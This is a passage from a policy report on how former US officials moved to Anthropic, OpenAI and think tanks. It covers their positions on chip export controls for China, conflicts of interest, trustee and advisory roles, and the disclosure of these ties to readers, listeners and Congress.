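The criticism was also useful to Anthropic, because Trump officials resented its hiring of Biden's staff and David Sacks had publicly attacked the company that October. The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, received the testimony in advance and published *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* with "Biden shortcomings" in the headline. Chhabra may have made the remark to help Anthropic, but that is a guess.

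### The customers Anthropic gave up

Anthropic did not sell its models in China, but Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it began refusing any company majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or another restricted region, wherever the company itself was based. The change affected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI*, which reported on a talk by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

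Chhabra told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies might use Anthropic's models to build products that competed with American ones around the world. He added that distillation was harder to detect when a customer used a model heavily. Anthropic was therefore giving up sales partly to avoid strengthening its competitors, although it also feared that Chinese security agencies would benefit from its models.

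The refusal gave Anthropic a better answer to the charge that it wanted other companies to pay for its policy. Nvidia had made a similar charge that spring, after Anthropic defended Biden's AI diffusion rule. "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI," an Nvidia spokesperson said, according to a news report carried by the blog Times of Ahmedabad (2025). Amodei replied in September that Anthropic was asking chip sellers to accept the same restriction it had placed on itself, and denied that the company was trying to manipulate the chip market.

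In June 2026 Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and the dispute led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls on chips for China, but it can lose customers when its own models are controlled.

### Their positions before the move

Before he entered the Biden White House, Chhabra wrote mostly about China, alliances and grand strategy. In February 2020 he and two co-authors published an essay in Foreign Affairs arguing that American progressives should embrace rivalry with China. Saif Khan, not Chhabra, wrote CSET's detailed plans for chip controls. Chhabra's early work is therefore good evidence that he favoured competition with China before Anthropic existed, but weak evidence of his views at the time on selling AI chips to China.

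His position in office is clearer, because he helped make the policy of keeping the largest possible lead over China. Explaining the policy to ChinaTalk in 2025, he said that Western governments had not been content to keep the Soviet Union two generations behind during the Cold War. The idea that such a lead was enough, he said, became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major rival. He also argued that any technology Chinese companies obtained would reach the military, because the companies could no longer refuse to help the state. He gave this account after joining Anthropic, but it matches what the administration announced in 2022.

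Anthropic supported chip controls before Chhabra could have worked there. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who had worked on China policy in Trump's first White House, called for strong controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), which The Wall Street Journal published on 6 January, while Biden was still president.

Later that month the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, but Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. Smugglers might supply tens of thousands, he wrote, but would struggle to hide a trade worth tens of billions of dollars. He therefore called controls the "most important determinant" of whether China, as well as the United States and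 its allies, would have such AI. He also wanted to ban the H20, a chip the Biden administration had left on sale to China, so Anthropic was already asking for tighter controls on it than the White House had imposed while Chhabra worked there.

Two longer documents date from the months when Chhabra may or may not have been at the company. On 6 March, in its submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) again asked for a ban on the H20. It pointed out that the chip was good at generating text, which developers need for the newer methods of training models to reason. It also asked for:

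- anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips;
- a lower limit on orders that could avoid review under the diffusion rule, then 1,700 H100s, or about $40 million;
- more money for BIS to enforce the rules;
- export controls on the weights of some models.

Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, reported that the position set Anthropic apart from Microsoft and Nvidia. Then, on 29 April, Anthropic urged the Commerce Department to keep the whole diffusion rule.

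| Issue | Biden policy by January 2025 | Anthropic, January to April 2025 | Chhabra's testimony, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Refuse the best chips but allow the H20 | Ban the H20 too | Refuse Blackwell and H200-class chips |
| Chipmaking equipment | Ban some tools and press allies to follow | Support for existing controls | Make allies match US rules; cut off components and repairs |
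| Computing power in other countries | License chip exports worldwide under the diffusion rule | Keep the rule and tighten parts of it | Stop Chinese companies from using chips remotely |
| American models | Control the weights of the most advanced closed models | Control some weights | Restrict access for companies headquartered in China |

Anthropic's support for the diffusion rule seems to have grown during those months. In February Amodei had called it a "less immediate concern", according to Jones. By the end of April the company was calling it "essential to winning strategic competition with China". Chhabra may have contributed to the change, as may Buchanan, whom Albergotti describes as one of the rule's key architects. But the Trump administration was then deciding whether to keep the rule, and that alone would have given Anthropic a reason to speak up.

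Anthropic's proposals on equipment became more specific after Chhabra arrived, and his expertise probably shaped them. He had negotiated with the countries that make the tools, and he raised components and repairs in the ChinaTalk interview before he took them to the Senate. Distillation was already a concern. Amodei had discussed technical defences against it in February, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025).

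### Why Anthropic hired him, and what it gained

Selection best explains this record. Anthropic wanted strict controls on chips for China, and it hired an official who had spent four years building them. Neither had to change position. Chhabra could oppose sales of the H200 without changing his views, because it is more powerful than the H100, which the 2022 rule had covered. Confirming this explanation would also require knowing whether Anthropic passed over equally able officials who disagreed with it.

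A shared outlook is almost as good an explanation. Chhabra and Amodei both believed that AI would soon transform military power, that computing power was China's main weakness, and that a short delay could therefore matter a great deal. Chhabra could have formed these beliefs at CSET, in government or through the NSC's informal contacts with AI companies. If Anthropic was among those companies, it may have influenced his thinking long before it hired him.

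He probably did not support the 2022 controls as a favour to Anthropic, since they helped all its American competitors and he stayed in government for more than two years afterwards. A favour is harder to rule out in the administration's last months, when it issued the December 2024 controls and the diffusion rule, because it is not known when he and Anthropic first discussed a job. But the diffusion rule would have been a strange favour, because it also restricted model developers and did not restrict the H20.

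There is little evidence that Chhabra made the rules complicated so that he could sell his knowledge of them. Chip exporters and cloud companies need the most help with compliance, but he went to a model developer to argue for tighter rules.

Chhabra's personal access probably gave Anthropic little influence over the White House in 2025. His political colleagues had left, the NSC directorate behind the controls had closed, and ethics law restricts some contacts between former officials and the government. According to Albergotti, hiring him made relations worse. He may still have had useful contacts among career officials, in Congress and in allied governments, but there would be little public record of private conversations with them.

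The November 2026 rule on remote access resembles what Chhabra had recommended, but BIS had also backed a bill on the subject, so the rule is poor evidence of his influence. His most urgent request was to keep the H200 from being sold to China, but within the month Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell it there.

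## Former officials at research institutes

Most of the officials who worked with Chhabra on the 2022 chip controls left government for research institutes and universities. Jason Matheny runs RAND, a large policy research group, and Chris McGuire is at the Council on Foreign Relations. Ben Buchanan teaches at Johns Hopkins University. Saif Khan joined the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank. David Feith, who held Chhabra's old NSC post for the first months of Trump's second term, went to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

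Conflicts of interest are less obvious at think tanks than at Anthropic, because think tanks do not sell AI models. But institutes take money from people and companies with a stake in AI rules, and some of their staff also work for companies. Matheny, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment have all held posts connected with Anthropic while running their institutes.

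### Where they went and who pays

| Person | Government post | Present post | Who funds the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | White House technology adviser, 2021–22 | President and chief executive of RAND | Mostly the federal government; Open Philanthropy has funded AI work |
| Saif Khan | NSC director; counselor to the commerce secretary | Fellow at IFP; director of the Center for Technology & Statecraft | Open Philanthropy is among IFP's funders |
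| Chris McGuire | NSC deputy senior director, 2022–24 | Senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations | Individual and corporate members, and donors |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI | Assistant professor at Johns Hopkins | A university; his chair bears the name of Dmitri Alperovitch |
| David Feith | NSC senior director for technology, 2025 | Senior fellow at the Hudson Institute | Donors have included conservative foundations, defence contractors and Taiwan's government |

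Khan worked for both sides of the Biden administration's argument over chips. Besides his NSC post, he was, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*, the principal adviser on AI policy to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who had been one of the sceptics in 2022. He also advised the House select committee on China, which Republicans created and have led since.

Trump dismissed Feith and several other NSC officials in April 2025, after the activist Laura Loomer had questioned their loyalty. Because Feith did not choose to leave, it would be hard to argue that he had shaped policy to win a job at Hudson.

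Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for most of CSET's work, also supports several of the institutes where former officials now work. In 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million for research on AI and biosecurity, and it has also funded AI work at CNAS. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, gave up a personal profit when he moved his Anthropic shares to his charity in 2025. But if Anthropic grows, the charity may still have more to spend on AI policy, including work at these institutes.

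Connecting a donor with a particular researcher is harder. Khan's biography at IFP and McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations list no funders for their posts, and an institute's general donors may have no say in its AI work. Taiwan's government, for example, has reasons to support Hudson that are unrelated to AI.

Buchanan's chair is named after Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, who with his wife funded a cybersecurity institute at Buchanan's school. Alperovitch shares Buchanan's view of chip sales. After Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its models, he said there were "even more compelling reasons to refuse to sell any AI chips" to such companies, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of mining Claude* (2026). Buchanan did not get his opinion from Alperovitch, since he had worked on chip controls for years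 before he took the chair.

### What they argue now

Four of the five have argued since late 2025 that the United States should keep its best AI chips from China. (Matheny had argued in 2023 that governments could oversee powerful AI through the chips needed to train it.) Their starting premise is that Chinese chipmakers are weak. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in written testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. He also cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000.

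Feith took his comparison of chip power from McGuire's research and used a production estimate that Khan co-wrote. A Trump appointee was relying on two Biden officials, which is a sign of real agreement between the parties. It also means that a senator who heard the same conclusion from Hudson, IFP and the Council on Foreign Relations would not be hearing three independent findings.

Buchanan and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy*, disputed the main argument for selling AI chips to China, which is that sales keep it dependent on American technology. They wrote that China buys foreign technology only until its own factories catch up, as it did with solar panels and electric vehicles. They pointed to reports, published within days of Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, that China would invest another $70 billion in chipmaking. Pottinger,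 who worked in Trump's first White House, had co-written Amodei's January 2025 article in favour of export controls.

Beijing then restricted imports of the H200, as a government would if it wanted its own industry to grow. This supports part of Buchanan and Pottinger's case, but the restrictions also meant that the sales helped Chinese developers much less than the two had feared.

McGuire's argument has changed with the technology. The 2022 controls were based partly on predictions of what AI would be able to do later, but he can now cite something it already does. In the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, he called April 2026 a turning point because American companies had developed models so powerful that they decided not to release them immediately. He described the models as cyberweapons and wanted Washington to block China's access to the most advanced technology before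 China had equivalent models.

Feith spent much of his testimony on gaps in the controls and criticised the administration he had served. He said the government was on course to add fewer foreign firms to the Entity List in 2026 than in any year for a decade. It had also left a gap in May 2025 when it stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule without formally replacing it. Chinese companies still could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips at home, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could. BIS told exporters on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

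He asked Congress to pass six bills. They would:

- limit exports of the best AI chips and let Congress review some licences (the AI Overwatch Act);
- push allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment (the MATCH Act);
- cover Chinese companies that rent chips remotely;
- require chipmakers to build in protections against smuggling;
- identify foreign developers that copy American models;
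- keep equipment from hostile countries out of subsidised American chip factories.

Smuggling is the hardest of these problems to measure. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's computing power. He took the smuggling as a sign that the controls were hurting Chinese developers, who would not otherwise go to such trouble. That is reasonable, but if the estimate is right, the controls have also failed to stop a very large supply of chips.

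Buchanan would have gone further on export controls than the administration he served. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he called his view "maximalist." He said the White House should have restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner and used the performance density test in 2022 instead of adding it a year later. A more aggressive policy, he said, would have used American law to stop nearly all sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including foreign-made tools, without waiting for the Netherlands and Japan to agree.

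He did not think controls were enough. He told ChinaTalk that a lead in computing power only "buys us time" and that the country would get "zero points" if its military and intelligence agencies failed to adopt AI in that time. He compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany learned to use first.

The former officials disagree about other policies. Feith thought the Trump administration had "some good reasons" to stop enforcing the diffusion rule, which Buchanan had helped to design. Feith also said strict export controls fit well with light regulation at home. Buchanan has written that the government might have to consider sweeping rules for AI developers if a single user could cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, he and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, warned in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* that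 AI posed immediate risks to national security and that the country had no strong plan to deal with them.

These arguments about chips are close to Anthropic's. In May 2026 Anthropic described the controls as "incredibly successful" and said that Chinese developers had stayed close through talent, loopholes and copying. Feith told the Senate much the same a few weeks later. Yet Hudson lists him only as a senior fellow, and his government work on China gave him his own reasons to support the controls. Agreeing with Anthropic about chips does not show that an official has a tie to the company.

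Buchanan's account of how he came to his view is better evidence of influence. He told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal came from a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing power. Dario Amodei wrote it with colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him. Buchanan said the paper and OpenAI's GPT-3 model convinced him and others about to join the Biden administration that computing power would be decisive. Anthropic's founders therefore influenced these officials before the company existed, through publicly available research. This is much more consistent with a shared outlook than with a favour.

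An institute can also allow differing opinions. The Council on Foreign Relations takes no institutional positions. It published a conversation in which McGuire and his colleague Sebastian Mallaby discussed the limits of the controls, under a title that included the words "Chip Bans Aren't Working."

### The trustees who oversee Anthropic

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold the company to its public mission when that mission conflicts with profit. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually elect a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

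A trustee who also runs a think tank has two sets of duties. The Trust needs members who understand national security. Trustees cannot gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price, but they are responsible for the company's success in its mission. Anthropic believes that the mission depends partly on staying among the leading developers, and chip controls affect whether it can.

Matheny faced this problem first. He was one of Anthropic's original five trustees while he headed RAND, which was advising on AI policy that would affect Anthropic and other companies. He stepped down as a trustee in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

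Fontaine, by contrast, remained chief executive of CNAS when he joined the Trust in 2025. CNAS researchers have published proposals to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. He had advised Senator John McCain, a Republican, on foreign policy, so he does not fit the complaint that Anthropic recruited only Biden's staff. CNAS was working on China and military technology long before Anthropic existed, so the link to Anthropic is not needed to explain its interest in chips. Still, a reader of a CNAS paper on chip controls would want to know that the institute's head helps choose the directors of a company that campaigns for those controls.

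Matheny's and Fontaine's choices are hard to reconcile. If Matheny was right that RAND's policy work could conflict with a seat on the Trust, so could CNAS's. Fontaine could answer that CNAS is much smaller and does far less work for the government, and that disclosure is enough.

### The advisory council

Fontaine also sits on Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which the company announced in August 2025 with eleven members. The announcement listed him as both a trustee and the head of CNAS. According to Anthropic (2025), the council's job is to find uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, strengthen the company's partnerships with the public sector and help develop industry standards. Unlike the Trust, the council does not elect directors.

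Fontaine's two posts are in some tension, because as a trustee he is supposed to check the company from outside, while as a council member he helps it work with the government. He was the only person on the original list who held both posts.

Of the eleven members Anthropic chose for the council, five had worked mainly with Republicans and five mainly with Democrats. The other, Dave Luber, was a career official at the National Security Agency.

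| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Republican senator, officials and advisers | Roy Blunt, Richard Fontaine, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, Josh Hodges, Patrick Shanahan |
| Democratic senator, officials and advisers | David Cohen, Christopher Fonzone, Jill Hruby, Mike Kuiken, Jon Tester |
| Career official | Dave Luber |

Anthropic's council includes a former acting defense secretary, a former deputy director of the CIA and the people who ran the nuclear weapons agency under Trump and Biden. They know how agencies buy technology and whom to call. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and special models for national security customers, and it was offering its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1. The council therefore looks more like help with winning and carrying out government work than a campaign for chip controls.

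In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Any private influence the council's members may have given Anthropic at the Pentagon was not enough to prevent the designation.

Two of the members, Hodges and Kuiken, were also serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on competition with China and has heard testimony from Chhabra. Hodges had been national security adviser to the Republican House speaker and Kuiken to the Democratic Senate leader. Both had left their full-time government jobs but were still advising Congress on a subject that affected a company they also advised. Anthropic named their commission posts in its announcement, which made the overlap public, but the commission's readers would have had to look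 on the company's website to find it.

Among the other members, Shanahan sat on the board of Leidos, a defence contractor, and Tester was a political analyst for the television channel MSNBC. Anthropic's announcement does not mention whether the company pays council members, which would affect how much weight these ties deserve.

### Cuéllar's move from trustee to executive

Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026, about six months before he left the Carnegie Endowment. He gave up his seat when he became Anthropic's head of global affairs that August, and the four-member Trust began looking for a replacement, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

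For those six months he was in much the same position as Fontaine. Carnegie publishes research on AI, China and export controls, and its president was helping to oversee one of the companies this work concerns. The overlap alone does not show that he influenced any publication.

Trustees are supposed to be independent of the company's managers, but Cuéllar later went from helping to choose Anthropic's directors to reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei. Like a government official, a trustee who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to upset the people who could offer it. It is not public when he and Anthropic began to discuss the job, so outsiders can't tell how long he was a trustee while discussing it. Companies in other industries often make people wait before they move from an oversight role to a paid one.

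Cuéllar's earlier work had also affected Anthropic. In 2025 he co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers with high revenues to report on their safety standards and on serious incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Selection again seems the likeliest explanation for his joining the Trust, since he had already published his views and the company already supported rules of this kind.

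Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and an aide in Obama's White House. A large part of his new job was to repair relations with the Trump administration. Oren Cass, a friend of Cuéllar's who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions. The San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) quoted Cuéllar as saying that AI policy had reached a "critical inflection point."

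### How audiences learned of Buchanan's work for Anthropic

In May 2025 Albergotti reported that Buchanan was advising Anthropic on safety and other issues, and that Buchanan opposed the Trump administration's deal to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Anthropic declined to comment, and one of the report's main sources was anonymous.

Buchanan confirmed the role later that year in *The AI Grand Bargain*, a Foreign Affairs essay he wrote with Tantum Collins, who had also worked on technology at the NSC. Buchanan and Collins (2025) cited Anthropic's estimate that AI would need 50 gigawatts of new American power by 2028, and added in brackets that Buchanan advised AI and cybersecurity companies, "including Anthropic."

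The disclosure was clear but easy to miss. The biographical note on the essay's first page listed Buchanan's university and White House posts but not Anthropic. The essay proposed that the government speed up power supplies for data centres, protect AI companies from foreign spies and buy more of their models. Anthropic and its American competitors would benefit from all three measures, so Buchanan's connection to Anthropic was relevant to the whole essay, not just to the estimate of electricity demand.

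In December 2025 the author note on his New York Times article with Pottinger described him as an adviser to "A.I. and cybersecurity companies," without naming any. Readers could tell that he had business interests, but not whether those interests gave him reason to support the chip sales that the article attacked, as an adviser to Nvidia would have, or to oppose them, as an adviser to Anthropic would.

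ChinaTalk told its audience less. Its introduction to the interview from the same period mentioned Buchanan's university, his White House work, his books and his time as an Oxford quarterback, but no companies. In the interview he said that the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon should be able to use new models from Google and Anthropic soon after their release. This interview is a better example of a missing disclosure than his later radio interview, because his own essay shows that he was advising Anthropic at about the time he spoke to ChinaTalk. Even the Washington Examiner's April 2026 story about links between Biden's AI staff and Anthropic did not mention that Buchanan had gone on to advise the company.

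The radio interview took place in November 2026, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. The company had been at the centre of a scandal over alleged chip smuggling to China. In NPR's *Ex-White House AI adviser weighs in on national security*, the host introduced Buchanan as a former White House official and closed by mentioning his professorship and new book. Buchanan said that keeping Nvidia's chips out of China mattered more than who ran the company. He wanted Congress to investigate smuggling and remote access, and thought the MATCH and Overwatch bills had a good chance of passing.

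It is unclear whether Buchanan was still advising Anthropic at the time of the NPR broadcast. If he was, listeners should have heard about it, because he was discussing rules that would limit the company's Chinese competitors. The case for telling them is weaker if he had stopped, though many people would still want to know about such a recent client. The transcript does not show whether NPR asked him about paid work or he mentioned it before the broadcast. His undated biography at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ben Buchanan*, also omits the role, but it may describe a time when he no longer held it.

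None of this suggests that Anthropic gave him his opinions. He had argued in 2020 that computing power was the key to competition in AI, and he told NPR what he had been telling White House colleagues since 2021. Listeners could reasonably have trusted him anyway, but they did not have the information to decide for themselves.

*The Bitter Struggle* (Buchanan and Collins, 2026) may add to the record of contacts between officials and companies. According to its publisher, the book describes briefings where the heads of AI companies gave private warnings. Company names and meeting dates would help show what part the industry played in the chip controls.

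### What the House asks its witnesses

Under the House of Representatives' Truth in Testimony rule, witnesses from outside the government must list federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments, that they or an organisation they represent received in the previous 36 months, if the money relates to the subject of the hearing. Since 2021 they must also disclose whether they are a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act for another, and the rule gives directors, officers and advisers as examples.

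If Fontaine testified at a House hearing on AI chips, he would have to disclose his seat on Anthropic's Trust and probably his place on Anthropic's advisory council. An adviser such as Buchanan should also disclose that role if he testified while holding it. A consultant who gives occasional advice could argue that he owes the company no fiduciary duty, even though the disclosure rule mentions advisers.

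The form does not cover donations from American companies or foundations. A RAND researcher would therefore report federal contracts related to the hearing but not a grant from Open Philanthropy. The form also does not cover shareholdings, a post that ended the month before or negotiations over a future job. Researchers can avoid listing what their institute receives by saying that they are testifying only for themselves.

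The rule applies only in the House, and the Senate has no equivalent that covers all its committees. Chhabra and Feith both testified about chips to Senate committees. Newspapers and broadcasters set their own rules, and their treatment of Buchanan shows how much those rules can vary.

### How institutes answer the charge

Institutes usually reply that donors do not control their research. RAND states in its publications that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control of its work and takes no institutional positions, and it publishes a list of its donors. These policies address pressure from donors more than they address a conflict like Fontaine's, in which the head of the institute has a duty to a company.

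CNAS has faced questions about possible conflicts of interest since the Obama administration hired several of its staff. When Senator Jim Webb asked Kurt Campbell, one of its founders, about them, Campbell said the institute had "kept a very clear line" and that none of its publications or public advocacy touched on anything the companies in question worked on.

The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks such moves, later accused CNAS of repeatedly breaking its own ethics policy. It pointed out that CNAS had received between $100,000 and $249,999 from Taiwan in the years before a 2020 report that recommended closer American ties with Taiwan. In another case, the embassy of the United Arab Emirates paid $250,000 for a private study of missile export rules, which CNAS later drew on for a public paper about drone exports. Both donors had an interest in what CNAS wrote, but this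 does not prove that their money changed its conclusions. Many American experts without such funding also favour closer ties with Taiwan.

CNAS could not defend its research on AI as Campbell did, by saying that its researchers stay away from its donors' business. Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells computing power to AI developers, has been a CNAS donor, and the institute publishes on the chips that both companies need. CNAS could still defend the work by saying that its researchers reach their own conclusions.

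## Trump administration advisers hired by OpenAI and Anthropic

Dean Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as a senior policy adviser in April 2025 and helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy. He left that August for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative think tank, and became OpenAI's head of Strategic Futures on 6 July 2026. Other former Trump advisers joined OpenAI and Anthropic that year. Anthropic had a particular reason to want them, because its earlier hires from Biden's staff had annoyed the White House, and in 2026 the government twice used national security powers against the company.

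### What Ball did in the White House

OSTP controls no budget and cannot give orders to agencies. Ball told the interview series Statecraft, in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that his influence came from drafting the plan. For most of its preparation he "held the pen", so when two agencies wanted different wording, he chose. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, and agencies did not see the whole text until the last minute. When Marco Rubio reorganised the NSC in May 2025, its work on AI also passed to Ball by default.

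Ball's admirers and critics agree that he was central to the plan. FAI credits him as a co-author. The Revolving Door Project calls him the primary author and the main architect of two July 2025 executive orders, one to speed up data centre permits and one to promote exports of American AI.

The plan contained more than 90 recommendations, but agencies did not have to follow them. It made no recommendation on which chips China should be able to buy, because BIS writes those rules. Ball told Statecraft that White House staff had heavily influenced Biden's chip controls, while Trump's White House generally left such rules to the Commerce Department. Ball therefore had less say over chip controls than Tarun Chhabra did at the NSC.

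### What he argued in each post

| Date and post | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Rules for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, before government | Doubted the chip controls but saw no way back | Had opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill |
| April to August 2025, OSTP | Enforce existing chip controls; close gaps in equipment controls | Deregulate; discourage state AI laws |
| Autumn 2025, after leaving OSTP | Limited chip sales to China could be reasonable; tighten equipment controls | Republicans could take catastrophic risks seriously |
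| May 2026, FAI | Tighten controls on both; stop smuggling | Require independent safety audits |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Not discussed in his first post for the company | Act collectively only on a small class of serious risks |

Three months before he entered government, Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the 2022 chip controls were either the wisest or the most disastrous decision of Biden's presidency. He compared them to Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery at home, which did not stop Americans from building their own mills. But American developers were already short of chips, and he expected China to keep building its own chip industry whatever Washington did. He wrote that loosening the controls would only help China do so.

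He was more open to sales just after he left the White House. He told Statecraft there was a "legitimate case" for selling China more chips, as long as the United States did more to keep chipmaking equipment from China. He wanted the government to set a formula limiting how far exported chips could outperform China's best chip, and how many of them companies could sell. He also favoured a worldwide licensing rule that would steer most chips to the United States, without the country tiers of Biden's AI diffusion rule.

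This was closer than his January view to the policy of the administration, which had just approved sales of Nvidia's H20. A former official may be reluctant to criticise recent colleagues, but he may also have heard better arguments for sales while in office.

When Ball testified to a House subcommittee in November 2025, he concentrated on chipmaking equipment and said little about chip sales (Ball 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*). American toolmakers could not sell many products to Chinese factories, but Japan's Tokyo Electron could sell equivalent tools. Ball argued that the United States was therefore bearing the cost of its policy with little of the benefit. The Netherlands also let ASML sell some older lithography machines to Chinese firms for making ordinary chips, and Ball said the firms stockpiled them or moved them to advanced production lines. If diplomacy did not close these gaps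 soon, he wanted Washington to use the foreign direct product rule against foreign toolmakers. Saif Khan and Chhabra had also made equipment central to their proposals.

By May 2026 Ball wanted tighter controls on the chips themselves, and argued for them in the New York Times article he wrote with Buchanan. They also called for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In the Arabic version in the newspaper Aletihad, independent bodies would check developers' safety claims and procedures under government supervision.

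The article explains the change by pointing to new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws that people had missed for decades in widely used software. It argues that China would have used such a model against American infrastructure. But Ball wrote the article with someone who had long wanted strict controls, so it is hard to know how much each of them compromised to agree on the text.

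The change also suited OpenAI, because it competes with Chinese developers. In June Ball wrote that he had been thinking about joining an AI company for a few months before OpenAI approached him, so he may already have been considering it when he wrote the article. The dates do not rule out that the prospect of a job influenced him. The call for audits makes that less likely, because audits would have put new obligations on OpenAI.

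On other questions, Ball and OpenAI had agreed for years. Both opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and both want federal law to override state AI laws, according to the Revolving Door Project. His first post for the company, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), is about the danger that governments or companies could use AI to rule without people's cooperation. Ball writes that any collective action against serious risks should be "as narrow and modest as possible". That position would suit a company that wants few rules, but one would also expect it from Ball, who called himself a classical liberal before he entered government.

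### Ball's terms at OpenAI

Ball explained the move in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter. His team reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and works on catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, AI's effect on jobs, and relations between AI developers and governments. The team helps write legislative proposals and the company's internal rules.

Ball said he would not have taken the job without a promise of independence. He does not need OpenAI's approval for what he writes in his newsletter, on social media or in his forthcoming book, and he can disagree with the company in public. He may have to stay silent about lawsuits, future products and other confidential matters. He did not expect to disagree sharply with OpenAI's leaders. They shared many of his objectives, he said, and "that's why I took the job!" His explanation is an example of selection, in which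 people join companies whose goals they already share, but it leaves open whether working at OpenAI will change his views.

He also wrote that he had always matched the tone of his public statements to the job he held. His statements in one job are therefore imperfect evidence of what he would say in another.

Ball remains a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. Graves and Bodach (2026), writing for FAI in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, welcomed his move to OpenAI as "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit." The Revolving Door Project lists him as an adviser to METR, a non-profit that evaluates OpenAI's models. Like Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank and is an Anthropic trustee, Ball has ties to an AI company and to organisations that publish work about it.

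### Huang, Lind and Liddell

By October 2026, Sihao Huang had also moved from OSTP to Anthropic, and Thomas Lind from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, to OpenAI.

Conflicts of interest are a greater concern in Lind's case. He was head of policy and a senior adviser to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross took part in the talks that led to export controls on Anthropic's models. Within days of the export-control order, Axios reported that Lind planned to leave and that his departure would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. He then joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor. Whether he had a conflict depends on whether he worked on the order and when he began talking to OpenAI.

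Huang, by contrast, joined Anthropic, a company that his own administration had punished. The prospect of a job there would have been a poor reason for an official to support the punitive measures, though it could have been a reason to oppose them.

Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. He had been a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House and, before that, a finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors. He had left government five years earlier, so he is a weak example of an official rewarded for recent decisions. His appointment is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* reported that it followed a public quarrel with the White House and that Anthropic used lobbying firms with ties to both parties.

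### How Anthropic's hiring became a political problem

Trump's AI staff already resented Anthropic's early hires from the Biden administration. The press presented these hires as partisan, as in the Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.

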